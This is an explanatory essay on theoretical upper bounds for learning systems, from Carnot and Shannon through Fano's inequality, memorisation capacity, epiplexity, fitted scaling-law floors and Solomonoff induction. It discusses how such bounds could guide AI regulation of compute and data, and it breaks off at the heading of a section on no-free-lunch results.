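# Theoretical upper bounds on what learning systems can achieve, and their use in guiding AI policy

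## What is an upper bound on a learning system, and why would a policymaker want one?

An upper bound on a learning system is a level of performance that the system cannot exceed if certain stated assumptions hold. A learning system here means any program that improves at a task by processing data, such as the language model behind ChatGPT. Some upper bounds apply to a single design, but the ones that matter most for AI policy cover every system that uses a given amount of data, computation or energy, including systems nobody has built yet. A limit theorem proves a bound of this broader kind and so separates what a resource makes possible from what it does not. Physics and communications engineering have long had limit theorems. Learning systems have several partial ones, from information theory, statistics, the theory of computation and thermodynamics, which differ greatly in how close they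 come to what real machines do.

Lav Varshney, an information theorist who served as a White House Fellow on the staff of the National Security Council, has made the most direct case for using such theorems in government. Officials began asking Varshney how to regulate AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Building the Future of AI*, a talk to an OpenAI audience, Varshney (2026) recalled that officials worried about capabilities but had no direct way to control them. They could control resources such as computing power and data, but at the time nobody had a good account of how resources turn into capabilities. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past models, related a model's size and training data to its error, and some numbers of that sort ended up in executive orders. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the same White House, has described in ChinaTalk's *Ben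 Buchanan on AI and Cyber* how a small team that moved early on export controls took scaling laws and compute into account. Varshney still lacked "an engineering theory that relates resources to capabilities".

Rules written today have to cover machines that do not exist yet, so a theory meant to guide them cannot depend on analysing a specific technology. Varshney takes as his models two older theories that apply to all possible machines.

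### Carnot's engine

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine and turned about 0.5% of the energy in its fuel into work. James Watt's engine, unveiled in 1776, managed about 2.5%, so it burned 75 to 80% less coal for the same job. But as the biophysics researcher David Jordan points out in *Limit Thinking* (Asimov Press, 2025), neither inventor could have known how much more improvement was possible, because nobody had yet asked how efficient an engine could be in principle.

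Sadi Carnot, a French army engineer, asked that question in 1824. In its modern form the answer is

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tcold/Thot

where Thot is the temperature of the heat source, Tcold is the temperature at which the engine dumps its waste heat, and both are in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Carnot did not have this formula. Carnot worked with a theory of heat that physicists later abandoned, and showed that the limit depends on the two temperatures alone; Kelvin and Clausius supplied the rest.

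A steam engine with a boiler at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K) has a maximum efficiency of 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Raising the steam to 300 °C (573 K) raises the maximum to 49%. Newcomen's engine had achieved about 2% of the cooler boiler's maximum, and Watt's about 12%. The engine that Rudolf Diesel tested in 1897 was 26% efficient, more than any engine running on the cooler boiler could achieve. It burned its fuel inside the cylinder at a far higher temperature, which gave it a far higher maximum efficiency. Diesel cited Carnot's theory as the reason for the design.

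The proof shows why no engine design can beat the limit. It starts with an ideal engine, which has no friction or heat leakage and can therefore also run in reverse, using work to pump heat from the cold side to the hot side. If a more efficient engine ran between the same two temperatures, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse. The more efficient engine would draw less heat from the hot side than the reversed engine returned to it, so together they would move heat from cold to hot with nothing driving them. That never happens, so the more efficient engine cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on pistons, valves or steam, so it also holds for Diesel's engine, which Carnot never saw.

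Jordan contrasts the two percentage points of efficiency that engines gained in the 65 years between Newcomen and Watt with the roughly 23 they gained in the 65 years after Carnot. This comparison probably overstates Carnot's influence, because metalworking improved over the same decades and most engineers ignored his booklet for its first ten years.

### Shannon's telephone line

The other model for a theory of AI limits comes from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), asked how much information any noisy channel could carry, whatever equipment sat at the two ends. For a channel with the simplest kind of random noise, equally strong at every frequency, the answer is

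C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B the bandwidth in hertz (the range of frequencies the channel carries), and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. A suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below C, but no code can do so above C.

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,400 Hz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise has a capacity of 3,400 × log2(1,001), or about 33,900 bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth would double the capacity, but doubling the transmitter's power would raise it only to about 37,300. An engineer can therefore use the formula both to find the ceiling and to decide which resource is worth paying for. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's history of modems, the earliest modems, in the 1950s and 1960s, ran at 300 bits per second. By 1971 one ran at 9,600, and in the 1990s the standard reached 33,600, close to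 the ceiling in this example.

Getting there was slow because Shannon's theorem limits the rate but doesn't cover the computation needed to reach it. Shannon proved that good codes exist by choosing them at random, but the obvious way to decode such a code is to compare the received signal with every possible message, and a block of k bits has 2^k of them. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, calculate that sending uncoded bits with one error in 100,000 takes about 7.8 decibels more signal than the minimum, or six times as much. Closing that gap was the field's main work for half a century.

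A family of codes that Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s, and that other engineers rediscovered in the 1990s, finally closed the gap. MIT News reports that these codes have come closer to the Shannon limit than any others and are now part of wireless standards. In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001) found one whose theoretical threshold lies within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, so it needs about 0.1% more power than the minimum. That figure, which Varshney likes to cite, holds for infinitely long blocks of data. When they simulated a somewhat simpler code with blocks of ten million bits, it came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, or about 0.9% more power than the minimum.

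In one theory the limit depends on two temperatures, and in the other it depends on bandwidth and signal strength. Anyone can measure these quantities, and neither formula includes the design of the machine. The limits are useful for judging real machines because engineers can get near them. A bound is *tight* if some system that could be built comes close to it. A *loose* bound may be just as true but is of little help, because everything anyone could build falls far below it.

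The assumptions behind a bound need as much attention as the formula. In 1998 a new standard let modems receive data at 40,000 to 56,000 bits per second over the same telephone lines. Shannon's theorem still held, but engineers had been treating the line as an analogue wire with random noise. The interior of the telephone network had since become digital, and a service provider that connected directly to the digital part could avoid much of the noise in one direction. An official who had taken 33,600 bits per second as a fixed limit of telephone lines would have seen it exceeded by up to two thirds within a few years. Jordan gives similar examples from biology. Some proteins seemed to find their targets on DNA faster than diffusion allows, until biochemists realised that the supposed limit assumed a three-dimensional search, whereas the proteins slide along the strand. John Hopfield found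 that cells assemble proteins about a thousand times more accurately than a system in thermal equilibrium could, and concluded that cells must use energy to check for errors.

### Ceilings, floors and amounts that are enough

People use the word "bound" for three different claims, and a policy that mixes them up can go badly wrong.

A *ceiling on capability* is the best performance possible with given resources. For example, a channel with a certain bandwidth and noise level can carry at most 33,900 bits per second. A *floor on resources* is the minimum needed to reach a given performance. Sending 10 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, for instance, requires a signal at least 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, times as strong as the noise. Costello and Forney derive the floor by rearranging the inequality for the ceiling, so in this case proving one also proves the other.

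A *bound on requirements* is evidence that a certain amount of a resource is enough. For example, the ten-million-bit code of Chung and colleagues shows that 0.9% more power than the minimum is enough, though by itself it leaves open whether less would also be enough. Such a bound shows that something *can* be done, which is close to the opposite of a ceiling on capability. People confuse the two because mathematicians would also call a bound on requirements an upper bound, since it is an upper bound on the amount needed.

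The difference matters for rules about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone proved no system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations could carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A government that inspected every training run of at least that size would catch every system able to do it, provided the proof's assumptions held. If someone had shown only that 10^30 operations would be enough, a government that inspected runs above 10^30 might catch nothing, because someone could first find a method that needs less compute. In communications, the proven minimum and the amount known to be enough are now nearly equal. For the tasks that worry AI regulators, nobody has a comparable minimum, so an estimate of how much compute is enough is weak evidence of how much is necessary.

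### Measuring what a learner has learned

To apply this way of thinking to learning, we need a unit for what a learner gets from its data, and Shannon's theory provides one, the bit. MIT's *Information in Physical Systems* describes information as what you don't already know, so you learn little from hearing that the sun will rise tomorrow and a great deal from hearing that it won't. An event of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and an event with a one-in-four chance carries two.

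In a hypothetical text, the next word after "Every morning Anna drinks" is "coffee" half the time, "tea" a quarter of the time and "milk" a quarter of the time. The average surprise for a reader who knows these probabilities is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is the *entropy* of the next word, H. No predictor given only that phrase can average less surprise, because the uncertainty is in the text itself.

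Now take a language model that has the probabilities wrong and gives coffee ¼, tea ¼ and milk ½. Its average surprise is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. This is its *cross-entropy loss*, the quantity that developers push down when they train a language model. The excess over the entropy, 0.25 bits, is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), and it is the part of the loss that comes from the model's own error. So

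cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The KL divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if the two sets of probabilities are swapped. It also measures how easily one can tell real text from the model's imitation. Each real sentence about Anna's breakfast adds an average of 0.25 bits of evidence that it came from the true source rather than the model. Forty independent sentences add an average of 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1.

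*Mutual information* is the number of bits one thing reveals about another. Suppose an earlier sentence always reveals whether Anna is having coffee. Half the time she is, and nothing remains to guess. Otherwise, the reader still has to choose between tea and milk, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty falls from 1.5 bits to 0.5, so the earlier sentence carries 1 bit of mutual information about the drink. Entropy therefore depends on what information the predictor can use, and the minimum uncertainty is lower for a model that can read further back.

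*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) uses these measures to apply the Carnot question to learning. It works out how well an optimal Bayesian learner would perform, meaning one that starts from stated prior probabilities and revises them perfectly as data arrives. This learner plays the role of the frictionless engine in Carnot's proof. If its prior probabilities are right, no other learner can do better on average.

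Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". A bit counts the same whether it settles which drink Anna chose or a step in making a nerve agent. Leaving out meaning was the right decision for a telephone company, but a regulator cares about what a model's output means.

### The scaling law

The formula that officials had in 2022 is built from the same pieces. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models. The smallest had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest over 16 billion, and the training texts ran from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then fitted the formula

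L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's cross-entropy loss per token, N its number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trained on. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model. It shrinks slowly as N grows. With the exponent α of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, halving the penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. E, the *irreducible loss*, is what would remain if both penalties vanished, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. On that reading, the other two terms add up to the KL divergence between the distribution of natural text and the model's predictions. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a government that limits training compute limits the product of model size and data.

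The paper's main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss, using the fitted values, is about 1.92 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Of this, 1.69 is irreducible, 0.09 comes from the model's size and 0.14 from the limited data. The irreducible part looks like the kind of performance ceiling a policymaker would want, since no future model of the same text could have a loss below 1.69.

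It is much weaker than that. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a published graph, refitted the same formula and got 1.82 for E. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Correcting the fit alone reduces the improvement still open to a model like Chinchilla by nearly a third, from about 0.23 nats to 0.16.

The choice of formula matters even more. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) still gives the usual reading of E, as a floor that no amount of data or model size removes. But *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the formula with a rival called Farseer on models trained on computer code, and Farseer's fitted loss falls nearly to zero as data and model size grow without limit. The paper supports this result by arguing that a long enough stretch of text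 occurs only once in a body of data, so there is no uncertainty about what follows it there. This argument seems too weak to me, because the programmer could have written the next line differently. Still, the disagreement shows that nobody has measured the floor. The losses in the experiments were all well above it, so its estimated value depends on which curve one extends.

The formula also falls short of a limit theorem in a more basic way. Its constants describe one type of model trained by the methods of 2022, and a better design could have smaller ones. It predicts only the loss, or average surprise per token, that a model will reach with a given amount of compute. It does not predict what a model with that loss can do, which is what officials had asked about. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, later tried to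 derive the link between loss and abilities from theory, partly in the hope that regulators could use it.

### What Varshney thinks policy would gain

Varshney expects limit theorems for AI to show which resources matter enough to be worth regulating. They would also separate the possible from the impossible, and in doing so suggest how to build systems that work close to the boundary. People could judge a system by its distance from the limit, not only by how far it beats the previous one, and engineers would have a target to work towards, as they did with Shannon's limit. The theorems would also help officials reason about what-if scenarios for technologies with no track record. *Engineering Theory for Emerging Tech Strategy and Policy* (Varshney, 2025) applies these benefits to three areas of government. In net assessment, the comparison of rival countries' strengths, analysts who know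 that a competitor's system is near the limit can tell how good it is even without a domestic system to compare it with. In regulation, a theory would connect the capabilities that officials fear to the resources they control. In industrial policy, a government could support the kinds of design that theory favours. Varshney also thinks that publishing a limit is a way to steer an industry, because a theory can change the world it describes, as when traders adopted the equations of finance and markets came to behave more like them. He complains that governments make little use of any of this, and that engineering theory is "largely ignored in technology strategy and policy".

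## How much can any learner extract from a given amount of data?

A learner's uncertainty and the information in its examples can both be measured in bits. If a learner starts with ten bits of uncertainty and its examples supply three, it cannot end up certain. In the early 1950s Robert Fano, an information theorist at MIT, derived a lower bound on how often such a learner will be wrong.

### Fano's inequality

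Suppose that one of M equally likely rules generates some examples, and a learner studies the examples and guesses the rule. Call the probability of a wrong guess P, and the mutual information between the examples and the rule I. Then

I ≥ log2 M − h(P) − P log2(M − 1)

where h(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The term log2 M is the learner's uncertainty before it sees anything, and the other two terms are the most that can remain afterwards. Someone who knew the guess could find the true rule by first asking whether the guess was right, which takes h(P) bits on average. In the fraction P of cases where it was wrong, they would then have to pick the true rule out of the M − 1 others. The examples must have supplied the rest.

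With 1,024 rules, the initial uncertainty is 10 bits. At an error rate of 10%, h(P) is at most 1 bit and the last term is just under 1 bit, so the examples must provide at least 8 bits. If each example provides at most half a bit, any learner needs at least 16 examples. A yes-or-no label that noise flips 11% of the time meets this condition because it carries at most 1 − h(0.11), or half a bit. Using the exact value of h(0.1), which is 0.47, raises the requirement to 8.53 bits, or 18 examples. These minimums apply regardless of the learner's design or computing power, even if it can choose which cases to ask about.

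Prior knowledge does make a difference, because the initial uncertainty is 10 bits only if all 1,024 rules are equally likely. If the learner already knows that one rule has a 90% chance of being right and the other 1,023 share the remaining 10%, it starts with 1.47 bits of uncertainty. A 10% error rate allows exactly that much uncertainty to remain, so the learner needs no examples to reach it. Similarly, a language model can pick up a new task from three examples in its prompt because its earlier training has already supplied most of the information it needs. It appears to exceed the information-theoretic limit only if that training is left out of the calculation.

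Fano's inequality gives the minimum amount of data that a learner needs. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) proves how much data is enough for an ideal learner. If the learner's set of candidate rules includes the true one, its average excess loss over T examples is at most its initial uncertainty divided by T. With 1,024 equally likely rules, the initial uncertainty is 10 bits, so the average excess loss over 100 examples is at most 0.1 bits per example. Ray Solomonoff's error bound applies the same idea to every rule that a computer could follow.

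### How many bits a reward carries

The same accounting underlies a common argument that reinforcement learning is slow. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training adjusts the model according to a score. Suppose the only feedback from each attempt, or episode, is a pass or a fail. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries h(p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%. The attempt itself adds no information, because the model produced it from its own parameters and random numbers. Picking out one of the 1,024 rules would therefore take at least 8 episodes at a pass rate of 50% and about 100 at 1%.

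A million episodes can carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A model that reads a 1,000-token worked solution, with an average surprise of 2 bits per token, receives 2,000 bits from that one document. Much of this may be useless detail about wording, but the gap between an episode and a document is large, and it is even larger per unit of computation when each episode runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

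This calculation holds only if the training process uses nothing but the final score. Error messages, search results and an opponent's moves also carry information, and a method that learns from them can gain far more than one bit per episode. A few bits can also greatly improve the performance of a model that has the right prior knowledge. If a model can already carry out 1,024 strategies and only one works, 10 bits are enough to identify it. The argument therefore limits how fast pass-or-fail rewards can teach a model new facts, but not how much its performance can improve.

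### Guarantees against the worst possible data

Fano's inequality needs a list of rules with their probabilities, which nobody has for photographs or prose. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded statistical learning theory around 1970, did without the probabilities and measured how flexible the learner's set of candidate rules is. Their measure, the *VC dimension*, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that draw a straight line across a plane and answer "yes" on one side can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle. They cannot produce all sixteen labellings of four points, wherever the points are placed, so their VC dimension is 3.

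A learner that must keep its error rate below ε, whatever the source of the data, needs a number of examples at least proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε. In the proof, an adversary chooses points that the rules can label in any way, labels them by coin toss, and makes most of them rare. Suppose that 1,000 rare points together make up 4% of the data. The learner can only guess the label of a point it hasn't seen, so it gets half of those wrong. To bring its error down to 1%, it must have seen at least 500 of the rare points. One example in 25 is a rare point, so this takes at least 12,500 examples on average.

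The VC dimension of a typical neural network is at least roughly as large as its number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters would therefore need billions of examples before anyone could guarantee an error rate of 1%. In practice, networks with tens of millions of parameters learn to classify photographs quite well from about a million labelled ones. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that any learner given too few examples will miss the guaranteed error rate on some source of data. In the worst case, the labels are set by coin tosses, so seeing one doesn't help the learner predict another. In natural data, a learner can infer a good deal about one photograph of a cat from the label of another. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the same criticism, that the classical theory measures the complexity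 of the candidate rules and ignores the structure of what is being learned. A government therefore couldn't use such a bound to conclude that a developer has too little data to build a capable system.

### What a parameter can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data much like the adversary's. They made each string by choosing 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no string helped to predict another. A model could predict these strings better than chance only by memorising them. They measured how much a model had memorised by calculating how many fewer bits it would take to write down the strings with the model's help.

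Morris and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They trained each one for a million steps on datasets of different sizes, with five random starts for each size. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in their table, with 6.86 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used few of the extra bits to memorise data.

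On ordinary web text, similar models memorised individual passages until they reached their storage capacity. As the dataset grew further, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting new text. Random strings are the worst case because they contain no patterns that a model could use to predict new strings.

The figure of 3.6 bits is a measurement, and other experiments have produced different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from models that had learned made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and measured about 0.8 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter on one model for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the main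 model unchanged. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with ten million parameters could store everything that twenty million pass-or-fail episodes could teach it.

All these numbers show that a model can store at least a certain amount. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau they measured is a lower bound on true capacity, because training may fail to find the best parameters. The only proven upper bound is the number of bits used to store the parameters, which is 16 per parameter in their main experiments.

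If the ratio of 3.6 bits per parameter held for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it could have memorised only a small part of that text. This limit should not reassure a regulator who is worried about particular pieces of dangerous knowledge, because a 2,000-word protocol contains roughly 12,000 bits, at about one bit per letter, and would fit into some 3,300 parameters.

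### Can a model learn from its own output?

A developer that runs short of text can have a model write more. Many people argue that this cannot help, and their reason is a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. Let W be some fact about the world, X some data about it, and Y anything that someone computes from X, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

so Y carries no more information about W than X does. For example, if a photograph is too blurred to contain any information about a car's number plate, no software can recover the number from it.

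Majumdar uses this inequality to derive a "reliability ceiling", the share of the uncertainty about the right output that a prompt can remove. In the earlier example about Anna's breakfast, the entropy of her drink was 1.5 bits and an earlier sentence removed 1 bit of that uncertainty, so the ceiling is two thirds for any model given only that sentence. The ceiling rises if the model is given more information. For a mathematical proof or a fully specified program, the ceiling is 100%, because the question determines what counts as a right answer. It therefore places no limit on reliability in the fields where AI has advanced fastest.

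The argument against synthetic data applies the inequality several times. A developer trains a first model on the original text, uses it to generate synthetic text, and trains a second model on that synthetic text. The second model therefore cannot contain more information about the world than the original text. This conclusion is correct, and a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output usually gets worse, because each round loses some of the rarer material.

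The argument fails when later data contain information that the original text did not, such as people's choices between two outputs or the results of a laboratory test of a hypothesis that the model proposed. The argument also does not account for what a learner can gain from computation alone.

The clearest case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that the rules of chess and the AlphaZero algorithm are both simple to describe, yet training produced megabytes of network weights that encode superhuman skill. In principle the rules determine the best move in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from watching a game. By Shannon's measure AlphaZero gained almost no information, because a fact that follows from known facts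 has zero entropy, however long it takes to derive. A real player cannot work out all the consequences of the rules, and self-play turned some of them into a form the program could use. The result of each game, a win, loss or draw, provided at most 1.6 bits, but AlphaZero also learned from the results of its own search at every position, so the limit on bits per episode did not prevent it from learning more.

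Self-play worked in chess because the rules determine who has won. No such rules determine whether an essay about history is correct, and a model cannot work out what happened in 1712 by computation alone. The inequality remains a good guide to facts of that kind, but it is a poor guide to mathematics, programming and games, where the answers already follow from the starting point.

### Information for a learner with limited computing power

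Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes computation into account. Imagine compressing a dataset into two parts, a program that captures its patterns and a list of the details that the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one that makes the total shortest:

minimise |P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data X with the program's help. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount of information that still looks random to such a learner.

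A pseudorandom number generator shows why the time limit matters. It stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits, and if the generator is good, no fast program can distinguish those digits from truly random ones. The Shannon entropy of the string is the length of the seed. Its time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the string, because the digits look random to any learner with limited time, and its epiplexity is close to zero, because such a learner can find almost no structure in them.

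Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computation can also create structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that switch on or off at each step according to the states of their neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the final row, so the conditional Shannon entropy is always zero. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, and the models soon learned to predict the final row perfectly. Rule 30 produces chaos, and the models made no progress. With rule 54, the loss kept falling as the researchers used more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so neither the length of a program nor the computation used to generate the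 data determines how much a model can learn from it.

They also trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, written in two formats. One listed the moves before the final board, and the other put the board first. Under Shannon's theory, both formats contain the same total information. The board-first format was harder to predict because a model had to work backwards to the moves, but the models learned more structure from it, as measured by epiplexity. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

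These estimates are still rough. The quick method adds up how far the loss at each point in training exceeds the final loss. It typically gives values several times higher than a more rigorous method, although the two mostly agree on which datasets have more structure. The proofs depend on the assumption that certain codes are impossible to break quickly. Even with that assumption, Finzi and colleagues can prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of a dataset's size, much less than they find in natural data. They also warn that structure in a dataset may be irrelevant to the task someone cares about.

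Even so, their work suggests that the amount a model can learn from a given body of text depends on computation. With a larger compute budget, a model can typically extract more structure from the same text, and less of the text appears random. If a government limited training data, it would therefore not limit what developers could learn from that data unless it also limited computation. The data-processing inequality also does not show that progress must stop when developers run out of human writing.

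### The floor under the loss

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues seems to offer a firmer limit in its term E, the irreducible loss. The idea that E measures the entropy of the data comes from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). If a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could imitate the data perfectly given unlimited data and size, the KL divergence between the data and the model would be zero, and only the entropy would remain in the loss. Some evidence for this reading came from images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, where extending the trend in dataset size gave an irreducible loss of 599 nats per image and extending the trend in computation gave 602.

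Text surely has some entropy, but E is fitted to the measured losses and can be above zero for other reasons. Henighan and colleagues also tested models on mathematics problems, where the question determines the answer and the true entropy is zero. Their fits still had floors of 0.28 nats per token when they varied model size and 0.14 when they varied computation. Some of this is probably due to test problems that were harder than the training ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar result for networks that learn to reconstruct another model's internal activity. A large enough network can do this perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, but the curve fitted substantially worse without one.

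Jeon and Van Roy (2022) give a theoretical reason for caution in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, which divides a model's loss into four parts, only one of which is entropy. They lacked adequate tools to study another part, the loss from making poor use of what the parameters contain. If some of that loss remains at every model size, the fitted constant includes it. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language, even with data from GPT-3, the largest language model they considered.

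Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the value at 1.69 nats per token, which Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, then revised to 1.82. Besiroglu's group read the loss of each training run, to within about 0.01, from the colour of its dot in the published graph. The original program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity being minimised so small that the program stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. The corrected curve also agreed with the compute-optimal rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which the original curve had contradicted.

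Besiroglu and colleagues had left out five unusual runs, in which large models were trained on very little text. Including them raises E again, to 1.89. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula to 217 of the smaller runs and got 1.89 or 1.91, depending on whether the fit used the losses or their logarithms. The last column below shows the result of applying each fitted formula to a model with Chinchilla's size and training data.

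| Fit to the Chinchilla experiments | E (nats per token) | Improvement still possible (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, over 400 runs | 1.69 | 0.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.16 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.12 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, 217 runs | 1.89 to 1.91 | 0.12 |

These revisions roughly halved the improvement that seems to remain for a model like Chinchilla, even though nobody trained a new model to produce them.

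Better fitting methods won't fully solve the problem, because a low floor with a slowly falling curve above it can match the same measurements as a high floor with a steeper curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that fit four sets of training runs, including the Epoch AI reconstruction, at least as well as the standard method's curve. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. Depending on the set of runs, equally good curves gave predictions that differed by a factor of 14 to 146 for the computation a model would need to reach a given loss. Part of the difference arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves proven to be within 1% of the best possible fit still gave predictions that differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a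 Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further it is extended beyond the data.

The entropy of a text, which is the floor on average loss, is no higher than the lowest average loss any model has achieved on that text without having seen it before. Measuring models' losses does not show how much lower the entropy is.

Even an accurate value for the floor would not show where a model's abilities stop improving. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate small images, then retrained them to recognise what the images showed. With larger models, the loss at generating images levelled off near the fitted floor, but the error rate at recognising objects kept falling along a steady curve. The last small improvements in loss apparently reflected much of what the models needed to tell objects apart.

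## How good could an ideal learner be?

Measurements of trained models cannot show how well a very different learner might do, so the alternative is to define a perfect learner and calculate its performance. This was easy for the learner with 1,024 candidate rules, because the example gave both the rules and their probabilities. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed a list that contains every rule a computer could follow.

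### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's learner predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. In the simplest case, the symbols are 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the processes that a computer program could simulate, including random ones such as a biased coin. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each symbol, the learner applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the symbol. Its next prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

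Suppose that "toss a fair coin" takes 5 bits to write and "alternate 0 and 1" takes 10, so the coin starts out 32 times as likely. The learner then sees 01010101, which has probability 1 under the alternating rule and 1/256 under the coin, so alternation is now 8 times as likely. If these were the only two hypotheses, the learner would put the probability that the next digit is 0 at about 94%.

Hutter (2001), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, traces the main justification for the method to an error bound that Solomonoff published 14 years after the original proposal. Call the true source μ. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability of a 1 and the true probability, and square it. However long the sequence runs,

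expected sum of squared errors ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

The proof is short. The true source μ is one of the learner's hypotheses and has a weight of at least 2^−K(μ), so the learner gives any sequence at least 2^−K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. On average, the learner's total surprise therefore exceeds that of a predictor who knows μ by at most K(μ) bits. The last step uses a standard inequality, which *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) also uses. With two symbols, this inequality limits the squared error at each step to at most ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35, times the expected excess surprise in bits at that step.

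For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to at most about 347 over an unlimited sequence. A learner that assigns probability 0.5 to a symbol the source fully determines adds 0.25 to that total, so it can make at most 1,386 such errors on average. The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy over the first thousand symbols. It also covers only errors in the learner's probabilities, and doesn't reduce the entropy of the source.

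The same proof shows that no computable predictor beats Solomonoff's on any sequence by more than a constant factor, a property that *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calls universal dominance. In bits, the other predictor's advantage is at most the length of its own program. Suppose the code that trains a language model, without its data, takes up a megabyte, or 8 million bits. If Solomonoff's learner were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens as Chinchilla, that code's advantage would average less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per token. The comparison has to be with the training code because a finished model has already been trained on the data.

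### Why there is no free lunch, and why it matters less than it seems

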